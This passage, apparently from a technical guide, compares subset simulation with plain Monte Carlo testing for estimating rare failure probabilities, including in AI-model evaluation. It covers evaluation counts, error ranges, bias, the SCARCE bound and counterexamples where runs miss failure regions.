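| 0.000001 | 6 | 43% | 5,500 | 5.3 million | 960 |

These errors are too large for many purposes, but the speed-ups apply to smaller errors too, because both methods need four times the evaluations to halve the error. For a 10% error at p = 0.00001, subset simulation needs an N of 15,300 and about 70,000 evaluations in total, compared with 10 million for plain testing.

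For the same error, subset simulation and plain Monte Carlo need equal numbers of evaluations when the failure probability p is about 0.02. At p = 0.05, plain Monte Carlo needs fewer. Subset simulation gives a tenfold saving only when p is about 0.0003 or less, and a hundredfold saving only when p is about 0.000015 or less. A reported hundredfold saving at p = 0.001 therefore means that the two methods were compared at different errors or that the method used was more efficient than standard subset simulation.

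The table slightly overstates the savings because it leaves out the extra round that about half of all runs need at these exact powers of ten. Including that round lowers the average speed-up at p = 0.00001 from about 142 to 129. At p = 0.01, it raises the average number of evaluations from 1,900 to 2,350, which eliminates the speed-up.

Beck and Zuev's formula gives a speed-up of about 800 at one in a million, compared with 960 in the table. Their figure is lower because they apply γ = 3 to the first level as well, and count N new evaluations at every level although the seeds need none.

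#### If the samples are better or worse than assumed

The value γ = 3 is an assumption based on experience with structural problems. It may be wrong for a language model when changing one token abruptly changes a prompt's meaning. The next table shows the speed-ups under other assumptions.

| Failure probability | γ = 0 | γ = 3, unrelated levels | γ = 3, fully correlated levels | Ten moves per sample, γ = 0 |
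|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 13 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.0001 | 75 | 23 | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.00001 | 480 | 140 | 30 | 54 |
| 0.000001 | 3,400 | 960 | 170 | 360 |

The γ = 0 column shows the most the standard loop could save, since it treats every Markov chain sample as an independent draw. In one such case, with p = 0.000001 and a 10% error, Bect and colleagues find that subset simulation needs 5,400 samples per level and 29,700 evaluations in total, while plain testing needs 100 million. Their formula holds when the chains mix well, and they count one evaluation per move. With γ = 3, the same accuracy would take about 104,000 evaluations.

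The last column is for the variant that copies the kept samples and moves each copy ten times, which is assumed to make the samples independent. Each later level then takes 10,000 evaluations instead of 900, but the variance at those levels falls only by a factor of four, so the extra moves increase the number of evaluations needed for the same error. They make sense when single moves leave the samples far more alike than γ = 3 implies, or when they are needed to stop errors at one level from carrying over to the next. If ten moves per sample were needed just to bring γ down to 3, the speed-up at p = 0.00001 would be 16, and at p = 0.001 plain testing would need fewer evaluations than subset simulation.

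### The ideal case

A larger p0 makes each step gentler, and the limit is the algorithm that replaces one sample at a time. Its error follows from the formula for equal levels. With γ = 0, the squared relative error is

(ln p/ln p0) × (1 − p0)/(p0N).

As p0 approaches 1, ln p0 approaches −(1 − p0). The two factors of 1 − p0 cancel, and what remains is

squared relative error ≈ −ln(p)/N.

The number of deletions, J, leads to the same result. In the ideal algorithm, J is a Poisson variable, so its variance equals its mean, −N ln p. The logarithm of the estimate is about −J/N, so its variance is about −N ln p divided by N², or −ln(p)/N. For small errors, this variance is approximately equal to the squared relative error.

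With N = 1,000 and p = 0.00001, the ideal algorithm has a relative error of √(11.5/1,000), or 10.7%. The standard loop with γ = 0 has an error of 21% for the same N, but it uses far fewer evaluations. For the same error, plain testing needs about 690 times as many evaluations as the ideal algorithm and about 480 times as many as the standard loop.

The ideal result assumes that each replacement is an independent draw from the region above the current threshold and takes only one evaluation, which no practical move achieves. If each replacement takes ten moves, and ten are enough to make it effectively independent, the run needs about 116,000 evaluations and the speed-up falls from 690 to 75. When a paper reports −ln(p)/N as the error of a run that makes only a few small moves per replacement, that figure is the best case.

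### Measured errors on engineering problems

Repeated runs on problems with a known answer can check the value γ = 3. Zuev and colleagues ran subset simulation 50 times on each of two problems. One was a linear problem with 1,000 random inputs and an exact failure probability of 0.001. The other was a computer model of a six-storey steel frame in an earthquake, where failure meant that some storey shifted sideways by more than 0.5% of its height. They estimated the frame's reference failure probability, 0.0089, from 40,000 plain Monte Carlo runs. The last row of the table comes from Zuev's 100 runs on a sum of 1,000 normally distributed numbers.

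| Problem | Failure probability | Samples per level | Measured relative error | Error from the formula with γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1,000 inputs | 0.001 | 1,000 | 28% | 28% |
| Steel frame | 0.0089 | 500 | 30% | 30% |
| Steel frame | 0.0089 | 1,000 | 20% | 21% |
| Steel frame | 0.0089 | 2,000 | 13% | 15% |
| Sum of 1,000 normals | 1.27 in ten billion | 3,000 | 74% | 33% |

The formula does well for the first two problems, given that 50 runs determine an error only to within about a tenth of its value. The frame results also confirm that subset simulation saves little when failures are fairly common. With 1,000 samples per level, it used 1,900 evaluations, or 2,800 when it needed a third level, and its measured error was 20%. Plain testing would reach the same error with about 2,800 evaluations.

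Zuev's experiment gave a similar break-even point. With equal numbers of evaluations, the two methods performed about equally well for thresholds below 60, which correspond to failure probabilities above roughly 0.03.

In the deepest case the measured error is more than twice the formula's. Zuev used a fixed step size at all levels, and steps that suit the early levels are too long for the later ones, so γ was probably above 3. But even with γ at its maximum of 9 for chains of ten, the formula gives only about 52%, so a higher γ cannot fully explain the gap. If the errors at different levels were fully correlated and γ were 3, the formula would give 103%. The measured 74% lies between these figures, which suggests that errors carry over from one level to the next, although the exact figure is uncertain because the estimate is so variable and was run only 100 times.

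Even so, each run used only about 27,000 evaluations, whereas plain testing would need about 14 billion for the same 74% error, some 500,000 times as many. The formula with γ = 3 would have predicted a speed-up of 2.7 million times, about five times too high. For extremely rare failures, the formula can be wrong by that much without changing the choice of method, but near the break-even point the same error would reverse it.

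Beck and Zuev compare the methods on a more irregular problem, three equations that Edward Lorenz derived from a model of fluid convection. They add random forcing and estimate the probability of failure, defined as the system leaving a certain ellipsoid within a time T. Failure is rarer when T is shorter. With 10,000 samples, plain Monte Carlo became inaccurate for T below 25 and found no failures below 15. Subset simulation with Markov chain moves and 2,000 samples per level gave a non-zero estimate even at T = 5. The variant that restarts runs partway through returned zero below 12. The comparison has no independent value for the shortest times, so it shows that subset simulation can still return an estimate there but not how accurate that estimate is.

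Schuëller and Pradlwarter surveyed a shared set of engineering benchmark problems in 2007. Beck and Zuev refer readers to that survey for comparisons with other advanced methods but quote no speed-up over plain testing from it. All the measured errors above come from researchers who helped to develop subset simulation. Their test problems have smooth scores and inputs built from independent normal numbers, both of which machine-learning systems often lack.

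### A published cost claim

Machine-learning papers sometimes give a simpler rule for the number of samples needed. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a version of subset simulation that learns its severity score from data. They write that it reduces the required number of samples from 100/p to about N × |log₁₀ p|. In their example, with p = 0.00001 and N = 20,000, subset simulation needs 100,000 samples and plain testing needs 10 million.

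The rule N × |log₁₀ p| correctly counts the samples in a run with fixed N, since each tenfold drop in p adds one level of N samples. But it isn't tied to any particular error, while 100/p is the number of evaluations plain Monte Carlo needs for a 10% error. When N stays at 20,000, each new level adds to the variance and the error grows. Keeping the error fixed would require a larger N, and the total number of evaluations would grow with the square of log p, or faster.

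At p = 0.00001, the example nevertheless supports the hundredfold speed-up that Wang and colleagues give. With γ = 3 after the first level, the squared relative error is 153/20,000 and the relative error is 8.7%. With γ = 0 it is 4.7%. Both are below the 10% that they set for plain testing. A run that reuses its seeds needs 92,000 evaluations, so the speed-up at equal error is again about 140 for γ = 3, and their figure is a little low. If the errors at different levels were fully correlated, though, the relative error would be 19% and the speed-up about 30.

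The rule is less reliable at other failure probabilities. At p = 0.01, it misleadingly implies that subset simulation needs four times as many samples as plain testing (40,000 versus 10,000). Those 40,000 samples would give an error of 4.7%, which plain testing would need 44,000 samples to match. At p = one in ten billion, the rule gives 200,000 samples, but the error with γ = 3 is 13%, and bringing it back to 8.7% would take about 435,000. A reader can check similar formulas by calculating the error that the stated N implies and the number of plain tests needed to achieve it.

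### Costs outside the evaluation count

#### Waiting time

Subset simulation takes 37 successive rounds of evaluations in the normal example, however many machines are available. If every evaluation takes equally long, 1,000 machines can complete the 654,000 plain Monte Carlo tests needed for the same accuracy in 654 rounds. Subset simulation then finishes about 18 times sooner, although it uses 140 times fewer evaluations. With 10,000 machines it finishes less than 2 times sooner, and with about 18,000 the two methods finish together. The tester still pays for far more computing with plain Monte Carlo, so the better choice depends on whether money or time is short.

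#### Uneven evaluations

Evaluations may also differ in how much compute they take. A search for over-long replies runs most of its evaluations on prompts that produce long replies, which take more compute to generate. Suppose that ordinary replies average 500 tokens and those at the later levels average 5,000. The 4,600 evaluations of the normal example would then produce 18.5 million tokens, and the 654,000 plain Monte Carlo tests would produce 327 million. Counted in tokens, the speed-up is a factor of 18. Later evaluations can also take less compute than ordinary ones, for instance if a driving simulation stops at the moment of a crash.

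#### Tuning and pilot runs

Plain testing has nothing to tune except the number of tests. Subset simulation needs a step size, a number of moves and a workable score, which testers often find by trial. Three discarded pilot runs, each as large as the final one, would quadruple the total number of evaluations and so cut a 140-fold speed-up to 35-fold, or a 4.4-fold speed-up to 1.1-fold.

Published comparisons may leave out the evaluations used to find good settings. Wang and colleagues say that their evaluation count for a conventional version of subset simulation excludes an earlier search of this kind. They also ran the competing methods on different machines and converted the run times to a common rate, so their run times are less direct evidence than their evaluation counts.

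#### Learning the score

Training a learned score can require examples of the failures whose probability the tester wants to know. Wang and colleagues, for example, build theirs from labelled failures and labelled normal cases. If the failure probability is 0.00001, collecting 100 failures by plain sampling takes about 10 million evaluations. Those evaluations would already give an estimate with a 10% error, so the tester would have no reason to run subset simulation. Deliberate attacks can find failures in fewer evaluations, but these failures may differ from the ones that ordinary inputs cause. The evaluations needed to build a score are easier to justify if the tester reuses the score in many later tests.

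#### One run for each score

OpenAI's deployment simulation used one plain Monte Carlo sample for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, whereas subset simulation would need a separate run for each. For 20 faults with a probability of 0.00001 each, subset simulation would still need only about a seventh as many evaluations in total as plain Monte Carlo for the same error. At a probability of 0.0001 each, it would need only slightly fewer evaluations than plain Monte Carlo, and for more common faults it would need more.

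#### Slow systems and simple questions

Subset simulation may still take too long even when it needs fewer evaluations than plain testing. Bect and colleagues describe a system that takes ten minutes per evaluation and fails once in a thousand runs. Plain testing would take almost two years to reach a 10% error. By the formula with γ = 3, subset simulation would need about 22,700 evaluations, which would take more than five months. They therefore combine subset simulation with a statistical model that predicts the system's score at untested inputs, and run the real system only where the result would be most informative.

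A tester who only needs a 95% upper bound of 0.001 on the failure probability can get it from 3,000 plain Monte Carlo tests with no failures, while subset simulation needs 22,700 evaluations to estimate a probability of 0.001 with 10% error. At 0.00001, the plain bound takes 300,000 tests and subset simulation takes 70,000, about a quarter as many. However, the plain bound doesn't depend on a severity score or an assumed γ.

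## Putting an honest error range on the estimate

The 39% relative error in the normal example depends on an assumed correlation factor γ of 3. With a real system, the tester has to measure the error, either from the chains of a single run or from the spread of several independent runs.

### Error from a single run

A finished run already contains the data needed to estimate γ. In the normal example, a later level has 1,000 samples in 100 chains of ten, and the next threshold is set so that 100 of those samples exceed it. If neighbouring samples in a chain were unrelated, both would exceed the threshold 1% of the time. To estimate γ, Zuev and colleagues count how often both actually exceed it.

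The level has 900 neighbouring pairs, nine per chain. Suppose both samples exceed the threshold in 65 of them, a frequency of 0.072. Subtracting 0.01 leaves 0.062, and dividing by 0.09, the variance of a single sample's 0-or-1 score, gives a correlation of 0.69. The tester repeats this calculation for samples two steps apart, three steps apart and so on, then combines the correlations into γ. The tester then puts each level's γ into the variance formula.

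The calculation needs no extra evaluations, but it often underestimates the error because it leaves out the resemblance between chains and the errors that carry over from one level to the next. Those omissions probably explain much of the gap between the calculated and measured errors in Zuev's test with the rarest failures.

*Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) offers a more thorough way to estimate variance from a single run, on the grounds that repeated runs often take too long. It covers a family of methods that includes subset simulation, and builds on work by Lee and Whiteley that tracks which early samples the final ones descend from. This matters because a thousand final samples that all descend from three early ones provide much less evidence than a thousand independent samples. However, any single-run estimator can use only information from the regions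 that the run visited.

### Error from independent repeats

It is safer to repeat the whole simulation with fresh random numbers and look at the spread of the estimates. The spread includes every source of random error, including the chains, seeds and thresholds, without requiring a formula for any of them. However, it won't show the error from a failure region that every run misses.

Repeated runs need not take more evaluations than one large run. A run with N = 10,000 takes 46,000 evaluations and, by the variance formula, has a relative error of 12% at p = 0.00001. Ten runs with N = 1,000 take the same number of evaluations in total, and their average has the same 12% error. The ten runs can also be done in parallel.

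Suppose the ten estimates, in failures per million, are 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 15 and 19. Their average is 10.3 and their standard deviation is 4.3, or 42% of the average. Dividing 42% by √10 gives a standard error of 13% for the average. With so few runs, the standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter, so a 95% range should extend 2.26 standard errors (the Student t value for ten runs) either side of the average instead of the usual 1.96.

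### Why the range belongs on a log scale

Errors in a product multiply. If a run's five factors are each 20% too high, its estimate of p is 2.5 times the true value. If they are each 20% too low, the estimate is 0.33 times the true value. The overestimate is larger in absolute terms, so the distribution of estimates has a long upper tail. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and sums of several modest errors tend towards a normal distribution, which is symmetric.

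For a relative error of 39%, the standard deviation of the estimate's natural logarithm is √(ln(1 + 0.39²)), or about 0.38. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way on the log scale, so its ends are the estimate divided and multiplied by e^0.74, or about 2.1. An estimate of 10 per million therefore has a range of about 4.8 to 21 per million. The usual symmetric calculation gives 2.4 to 17.6 per million, which is too low at both ends. At a relative error of 74%, the symmetric range would begin below zero.

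Theory supports both the normal and the log-normal shape under different conditions, though the two are nearly the same when the error is small. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2015) proves that the estimate becomes normally distributed as the number of samples grows. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) describes the case where failures become rarer as the number of samples grows, so that the error never shrinks. In the ideal version that replaces one sample at a time, the ratio of the estimate to the true value then follows a log-normal distribution with mean 1 and median e^(−σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the ratio's logarithm.

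With σ = 0.38, the median estimate is 0.93 times the true value, so a typical run is 7% too low even though the average over many runs is correct. Allowing for this would move the range above up by 7%. For the same reason, a tester should average the estimates themselves and use logarithms only for the range. The ten estimates above average 10.3 per million, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 9.5. Their 95% range, calculated on the log scale, is 7.6 to 13.9 per million.

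#### When a few runs carry the average

The upper tail can be far heavier than the log-normal calculation suggests. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle moving at random between two low-energy regions and estimated the chance that it reached the far region before returning to the near one. They made 6 million runs of 100 samples each. In one setting, where the score was closeness to the far region, the average estimate was 1.3 in ten billion. The highest 1,000 runs, or one in 6,000, contributed about 93% of that average, and without them it fell to 0.09 in ten billion.

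A hundred repeats would have had less than a 2% chance of including any of those runs. The tester would probably have seen estimates far below the true value and computed a range that excluded it. Specialists call this "apparent bias" because having too few repeats makes the method look biased. When the score was distance from the starting point, the highest 1,000 runs supplied only about a fifth of the average.

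An unusually high estimate should therefore stay in the average. It may come from the one run that found an important kind of failure, and dropping it as an outlier would lower the average and narrow its error range.

### Bias from choosing thresholds on the same samples

Subset simulation uses the same samples to place a threshold and to estimate the probability of exceeding it. Bect and colleagues note that the estimate would be unbiased if the tester fixed all the thresholds beforehand. Adaptive thresholds introduce a bias of order 1/N, where N is the number of samples per level, so doubling N roughly halves the bias.

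The bias is easy to calculate in the ideal case where all samples at a level are independent. Let U be the true probability of exceeding a threshold chosen by sorting. The algorithm records this probability as 0.1, which multiplies the estimate by 0.1/U. This factor averages exactly 1 if the threshold sits at the best discarded sample. If the threshold sits at the worst kept sample, the average is 100/99 for N = 1,000, or about 1% too high. The standard rule puts the threshold halfway between the two, which gives a bias of about 0.5% per level and 2% over the four intermediate thresholds of the normal example.

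A 2% bias hardly matters beside a 39% random error. Bias matters more when the tester averages many small runs, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. A hundred runs with N = 100 take the same 46,000 evaluations as ten runs with N = 1,000, and the random error of the average is about 12% either way, but in the ideal case the smaller runs have a bias of roughly 20%. Ten or twenty runs of reasonable size are therefore a better use of the evaluations than a hundred tiny ones.

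#### Variants without bias

One remedy is to choose the thresholds in a pilot run, then estimate the probabilities in a second, independent run with those thresholds fixed. This removes the bias but requires an extra run. The level estimates then vary around 0.1, so the tester can also see some of the error.

Another remedy is to handle the adaptive thresholds more carefully. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that adaptive multilevel splitting is unbiased no matter how many samples it discards per step, provided each replacement is an exact draw from above the threshold. Markov chain moves do not provide exact independent draws.

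Bréhier and colleagues proved in 2015 that the estimate is unbiased without that condition for simulations that unfold in random steps, if the algorithm restarts runs partway through. The result holds for any score, any number of samples and any minimum number discarded per iteration. It could apply to a driving simulation with randomness at each time step, but it does not cover the standard loop, which uses Markov chain moves on complete inputs.

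Where the proof applies, every score leads to the same average estimate, so a tester can check whether runs steered by different scores agree within their errors. In the hardest setting of the particle problem, the ranges from three scores still did not overlap after 6 million runs, and Bréhier and colleagues took this as a sign that they needed more runs.

The proof requires that when several samples tie at the threshold score, the algorithm discards all of them together and reduces the estimate by the fraction discarded. Bréhier and colleagues tested a version that always discarded one sample, on a random walk problem where the true probability was 1.2 in ten billion. The average estimate was 0.014 in ten billion, about 86 times too low. They attribute the error to the extra steps this version takes, each of which lowers the estimate. Scores that take only a few values, such as a judge's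 grades from 1 to 5, produce many ties.

### The Bayesian post-processor

Zuev and colleagues propose a way to get a probability distribution for p from a single run. For each level, the tester first treats all values of the level probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then updates on the samples. If n of N samples exceed the next threshold, the result is a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 and N − n + 1. For 100 out of 1,000, this is a narrow curve around 0.1. Multiplying the uncertain level probabilities gives a distribution for p, which Zuev and colleagues approximate with a single beta distribution.

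A distribution is convenient for decisions because the tester can average the loss from deploying a system over all plausible values of p instead of using one estimate. The method changes only how the tester processes the results, so it needs no further evaluations.

Its weakness is that it treats the Markov chain samples as independent, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Zuev and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the distribution will generally be narrower than the spread of repeated runs. Their own experiments show by how much:

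| Problem | Samples per level | Relative spread of the Bayesian distribution | Relative error over 50 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1,000 inputs | 1,000 | 16% | 28% |
| Steel frame | 500 | 19% | 30% |
| Steel frame | 1,000 | 13% | 20% |
| Steel frame | 2,000 | 9.5% | 13% |

On the linear problem, the real error is 1.75 times the Bayesian one. If errors are roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 74% of the time. A tester with an estimate of γ could reduce the mismatch by dividing both n and N by 1 + γ before forming the beta distribution. With γ = 3, for example, 100 out of 1,000 would count as 25 out of 250.

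### A bound that holds at every level

Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for SCARCE, their version of subset simulation, and it doesn't require an estimate of γ. For any d between 0 and 1, the estimate is at most the true value divided by d, with probability at least 1 − d. With d = 0.05, the estimate exceeds 20 times the true value in at most 5% of runs.

If the method does not overestimate on average, the ratio of the estimate to the true value has a mean of at most 1. The ratio is also never negative, so it cannot exceed 20 more than 5% of the time, since those cases alone would push the mean above 1. Ville's inequality extends the argument to all levels at once, so the guarantee still holds if the tester stops early because of the results so far.

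Wang and colleagues call the result an upper bound, but it is an upper bound on the estimate. Rearranged to say something about the unknown p, it becomes

p ≥ d × estimate.

If a run estimates p at 10 per million, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.5 per million. This lower bound might help show that a system fails too often. But a safety argument needs an upper bound, and the guarantee doesn't rule out a p of one in a thousand or even one in ten.

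No similar argument limits underestimates. In the particle problem, the method was unbiased, yet nearly all runs gave estimates far below the true value, and rare, very large estimates brought the average up to it. An estimator can therefore satisfy the SCARCE guarantee and still almost always return a number that is much too low.

#### The assumption behind it

The proof assumes that, given everything the run has produced so far, the expected estimate of each level probability is no higher than the true one. At the intermediate levels the estimate is always p0, so the assumption holds only if the true probability of exceeding each chosen threshold is at least p0. Random error puts a threshold too high about half the time, which makes the true probability less than p0.

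Wang and colleagues concede that the direction of the bias is not guaranteed when N is finite, but they regard the assumption as empirically satisfied. As evidence, they cite image-classifier experiments in which the average estimates were between 0.997 and 1.002 times the reference value. These results show that the errors in those averages were small, but not that every level probability was at least p0.

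The guarantee probably still holds in a slightly weaker form. In the ideal case above, the estimate is about 2% too high on average, so the chance that it exceeds 20 times the true value is at most 5.1% instead of 5%. But this again assumes independent samples, and poorly mixing chains could cause a larger bias.

A tester can check the assumption at the first threshold by drawing fresh inputs and counting how many exceed it. Only one ordinary input in 10,000 exceeds the fourth threshold, so the same check there would need about as many evaluations as the plain testing that subset simulation is meant to replace. Wang and colleagues advise reading the bound as a qualitative guarantee, since at 95% confidence it allows a 20-fold overestimate.

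### The same evaluations spent on plain testing

Suppose a tester has 4,600 evaluations and the true failure probability, p, is 10 per million. Plain testing would find no failures about 95% of the time, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 650 per million. The table compares this bound with the error range from a subset simulation of the same size that happens to estimate p correctly.

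| Method | 95% statement about p, per million | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Log-scale range with γ = 3 | 4.8 to 21 | Correct γ, unrelated errors at different levels, no missed failures |
| Bayesian post-processor | 6.6 to 15 | Independent samples, no missed failures |
| SCARCE bound | At least 0.5 | No overestimation on average at any level |
| Plain testing, no failures | At most 650 | Independent inputs |

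The upper end of the log-scale range is about 30 times lower than the plain Monte Carlo bound, but its reliability depends on how well the score guided the chains. The plain bound would hold even if the score were useless. Both depend on the input distribution and on a correct definition of failure.

A subset simulation also contains a small plain Monte Carlo test. Its first 1,000 inputs are independent draws, so if none of them fails, p is below 0.003 with 95% confidence, whatever happens at later levels. Ten repeats contain 10,000 such draws, and if none of those fails, the bound drops to 0.0003. This upper limit requires no extra tests and does not rely on Markov chains.

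### What to report

Testers who publish an estimate should include the result of every independent run, even those that returned zero or looked like outliers. They can then give the average and its log-scale range, and say whether the range comes from repeated runs, estimated γ values or a Bayesian calculation. If they could do only one run, they should report γ and the acceptance rate at each level and say that the range probably understates the error.

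The reader also needs the number of samples per level, the level probability, the type and number of moves, and how the algorithm treats ties. Without these, nobody can judge the bias or repeat the calculation. The total number of evaluations should include the pilot runs.

The upper bound from the independent first-level draws belongs beside the main estimate, labelled as weaker but safer. Zuev notes that engineers often use plain Monte Carlo to check other methods, and a tester can do the same at one of the run's intermediate thresholds. About 100,000 plain tests would measure a probability of one in a thousand to within 10%. That is precise enough to expose a large error in the early levels, but it would not check the later ones.

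## How a run can miss failures without showing it

Repeating a subset simulation shows how much its estimate varies by chance. But every repeat can give roughly the same estimate, a hundred times too low, if most failures lie where the severity score doesn't indicate that they are nearby. A one-variable example, small enough to check by hand, shows how this happens.

### Two failure regions

The input x is a single standard normal number, and the system fails when x is above 5 or below −4. The score equals x except below −4, where it jumps to 10 because those inputs are failures. Inputs just above −4 have scores among the lowest, so the score doesn't guide the search towards the failures below −4.

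The probability that x is above 5 is 0.29 per million, and the probability that x is below −4 is 31.7 per million. The failure probability p is therefore about 32 per million, and the left region accounts for 99% of it.

In a run with N = 1,000 and p0 = 0.1, the chance that none of the first 1,000 draws falls below −4 is (1 − 0.0000317)^1,000, or 96.9%. If none does, the top 100 samples all lie above about 1.28, and later moves practically never reach the region below −4. With conditional sampling at ρ = 0.8, proposals from 1.28 have mean 1.02 and standard deviation 0.6, so −4 is more than eight standard deviations away. The run moves right through six thresholds and ends after 6,400 evaluations with an estimate near 0.29 per million. With γ = 3, the relative error is 45% and the 95% range is 0.12 to 0.66 per million, far below the true value of 32 per million.

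About 3% of runs draw an input below −4 at the start. Its high score makes it a seed, and its chain of ten samples stays in the left region. All ten pass the next cut and start new chains, which gives 100 failures among 1,000 samples. The run then stops with an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1,000 per million. Plain testing would give the same estimate after one failure in 1,000 draws.

| Draws below −4 among the first 1,000 | Share of runs | Typical estimate, per million | Compared with the true value |
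|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 0.29 | 110 times too low |
| One | 3.1% | 1,000 | 31 times too high |
| Two or more | 0.05% | 2,000 or more | At least 63 times too high |

The average estimate, weighted by the share of runs that produce each value, is 32 per million. This is correct, but no single run comes close to it. The relative error over all runs is about 560%. Plain testing has the same error with 1,000 evaluations, while subset simulation here uses an average of about 6,300 per run, or about six times as many.

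Ten repeats would probably not reveal the problem. There is a 73% chance that all ten miss the left region, and their average would then have a standard error of only about 14%. The tester needs about 95,000 first-level draws to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one input below −4, which takes 95 runs and about 600,000 evaluations.

### Regions that drop out along the way

In the example above, the run never sampled the left region. A run can also lose a region that it did sample, if a later cut happens to leave no seeds there. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) describe failure distributions with several dominant regions as a prominent challenge for estimation.

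Breitung (2017) tested this in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, using two normal inputs and defining failure as the absolute value of their product exceeding 15. The failures form four regions, one for each combination of the inputs' signs. Of 50 runs with 500 samples per level, nine found all four regions, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region.

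In this case, a run left with only one of the four regions still estimates the right probability, although Breitung warns that such runs may systematically underestimate p. The four regions are mirror images, so the share of samples that exceeds the next threshold is the same in each. Subset simulation estimates p by multiplying its estimates of these shares, not by adding up the regions it has found. The estimate is wrong when the lost region would have held a growing share of the samples at later levels, as the left region does in the first example.

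Losing a failure region still matters to developers who want to fix the faults, because they see only some of the ways the system fails. A simple sign of this is that separate runs end with different kinds of failure.

### Scores that point the wrong way early

Breitung's best-known counterexample also has two normal inputs. The system fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5, so the first input causes 99% of failures. At first, the score rises ten times faster with the second input than with the first. It rises only a tenth as fast with the second input once that input passes 2, and ten times faster with the first input once that one passes 3.5. By then the run has usually discarded the samples that were moving toward failure through the first input.

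Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, ran subset simulation on this problem 100 times with 500 samples per level. They used 100 million plain Monte Carlo samples to get a reference value of 32 per million for p. Seventy-seven runs missed the main region, and the other 23 tended to overestimate p. The average estimate across all 100 runs was 24 per million, which implies that these 23 averaged roughly 100 per million, about three times the reference value.

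#### Combining scores on different scales

In another of Breitung's cases, a system has two parts. One fails when its input exceeds 5 and the other when its input falls below −4. Each part has a margin that shrinks to zero at failure, and the system's margin is the smaller of the two. When both margins were straight lines, subset simulation gave about the right failure probability, 31.7 per million. Breitung then replaced the second margin with an S-shaped curve that stays almost flat until the input nears −4, and reports that the estimate fell to 0.29 per million.

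The formula he prints should not produce that error. Its S-shaped margin never exceeds 0.5, while the other margin starts near 5, so the S-shaped margin is almost always the smaller. Since only the ranking matters, even its slight slope leads the samples to the correct region. The search goes wrong only if the S-shaped margin starts out about as large as the other. The general point still holds, because rescaling one of several combined scores changes which inputs rank highest, while rescaling the whole score does not.

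*Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) studies this sensitivity and proposes an improvement. A cruder remedy is to run a separate simulation for each part, which avoids comparing their scores. Apart from random error, the sum of the estimates is an upper limit on the combined probability, and it is nearly exact if the parts rarely fail together.

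#### Replies to the counterexamples

To address this, Kinnear and DiazDelaO split the input space during the run and select the best samples within each part. They test the midpoint between pairs of samples. If the midpoint scores lower than both, the two samples probably lie on separate slopes. An algorithm groups the samples accordingly, and a classifier draws a boundary between the groups. Testing every pair among 50 samples takes 1,225 evaluations. In their tests with two inputs, the method outperformed standard subset simulation over a wide range of settings, but they expect the boundary to be harder to learn when there are many inputs.

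Splitting would not have helped in the first example. There the score rises steadily from left to right, so every midpoint scores higher than the lower-scoring of its two samples, and the algorithm would not split until it had already drawn a failure on the left.

*Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) tries a different remedy on Breitung's best-known counterexample. It fits an approximate model of the score and refines it region by region. Most runs at first underestimated the failure probability, as the counterexample was designed to make them do, but then found the larger failure region. The median run stopped after 400 evaluations. This is encouraging for fast approximations of smooth problems with two inputs, but a prompt or an image has far more dimensions.

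Breitung (2019) published the cases as counterexamples in a journal article, *The geometry of limit state function graphs and subset simulation*, and the OpenTURNS documentation now warns users about them. Breitung accepts that more samples would fix each counterexample, but objects that subset simulation doesn't show the user when more are needed. He therefore recommends it only where an independent method can verify the result. He prefers to search for the most likely failure points, called design points, and calculate the probability around each, though this search also has to start from several places to find them all.

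A sudden bend in the plot of estimated probability against threshold may indicate that a run has missed failures. Breitung says that Au and Wang recommend looking for such a bend in a related case, but he doubts that these plots reveal most of his own counterexamples. In the two-region example, a run that misses the left side produces a smooth curve.

### Flat and tied scores

A plateau is a region where the score does not change. Suppose 300 of 1,000 samples tie for the highest score and the algorithm keeps 100 of them arbitrarily. It records a factor of 0.1, although 30% of the samples reached the threshold, so the estimate is a third of what it should be. At the next level, every sample has that same score. If the algorithm again keeps 100 and records 0.1, it divides the estimate by ten even though every sample reached the threshold.

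The symptom is a threshold that stays the same for two rounds. The remedy is to keep all the tied samples and record their actual share. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub also let the number of samples and the level probability vary from level to level. Correct counting prevents the false factors but doesn't help the samples cross the plateau. If one input in 10,000 on the plateau is a failure, the run needs tens of thousands of evaluations at that level to find a few, just as plain testing would within the plateau.

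### Chains that barely move

A low acceptance rate shows that moves are too long, but moves that are too short are harder to detect because nearly all of them are accepted.

Prompts built from random numbers can hide this second problem. Eshra and colleagues turn each set of random numbers into a prompt by choosing the nearest available tokens, which divides the space of random numbers into cells whose points all give the same tokens. A move within a cell leaves the prompt, the reply and the score unchanged, so it always passes the level test. The acceptance rate can be high even when the chain tests the same prompt repeatedly, so the tester should also count how many different prompts each level contains.

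Another useful count is the number of seed families that survive. The tester labels the 100 seeds above the first threshold and gives every later sample the label of the seed it descends from. Some families disappear even when the chains work perfectly. If every sample were independent, each would have a 10% chance of passing the next threshold, so a family of ten would have a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, chance of at least one survivor. Repeating the calculation for the normal example gives about 65, 49 and 40 families after the next three thresholds, and 33 among the failures.

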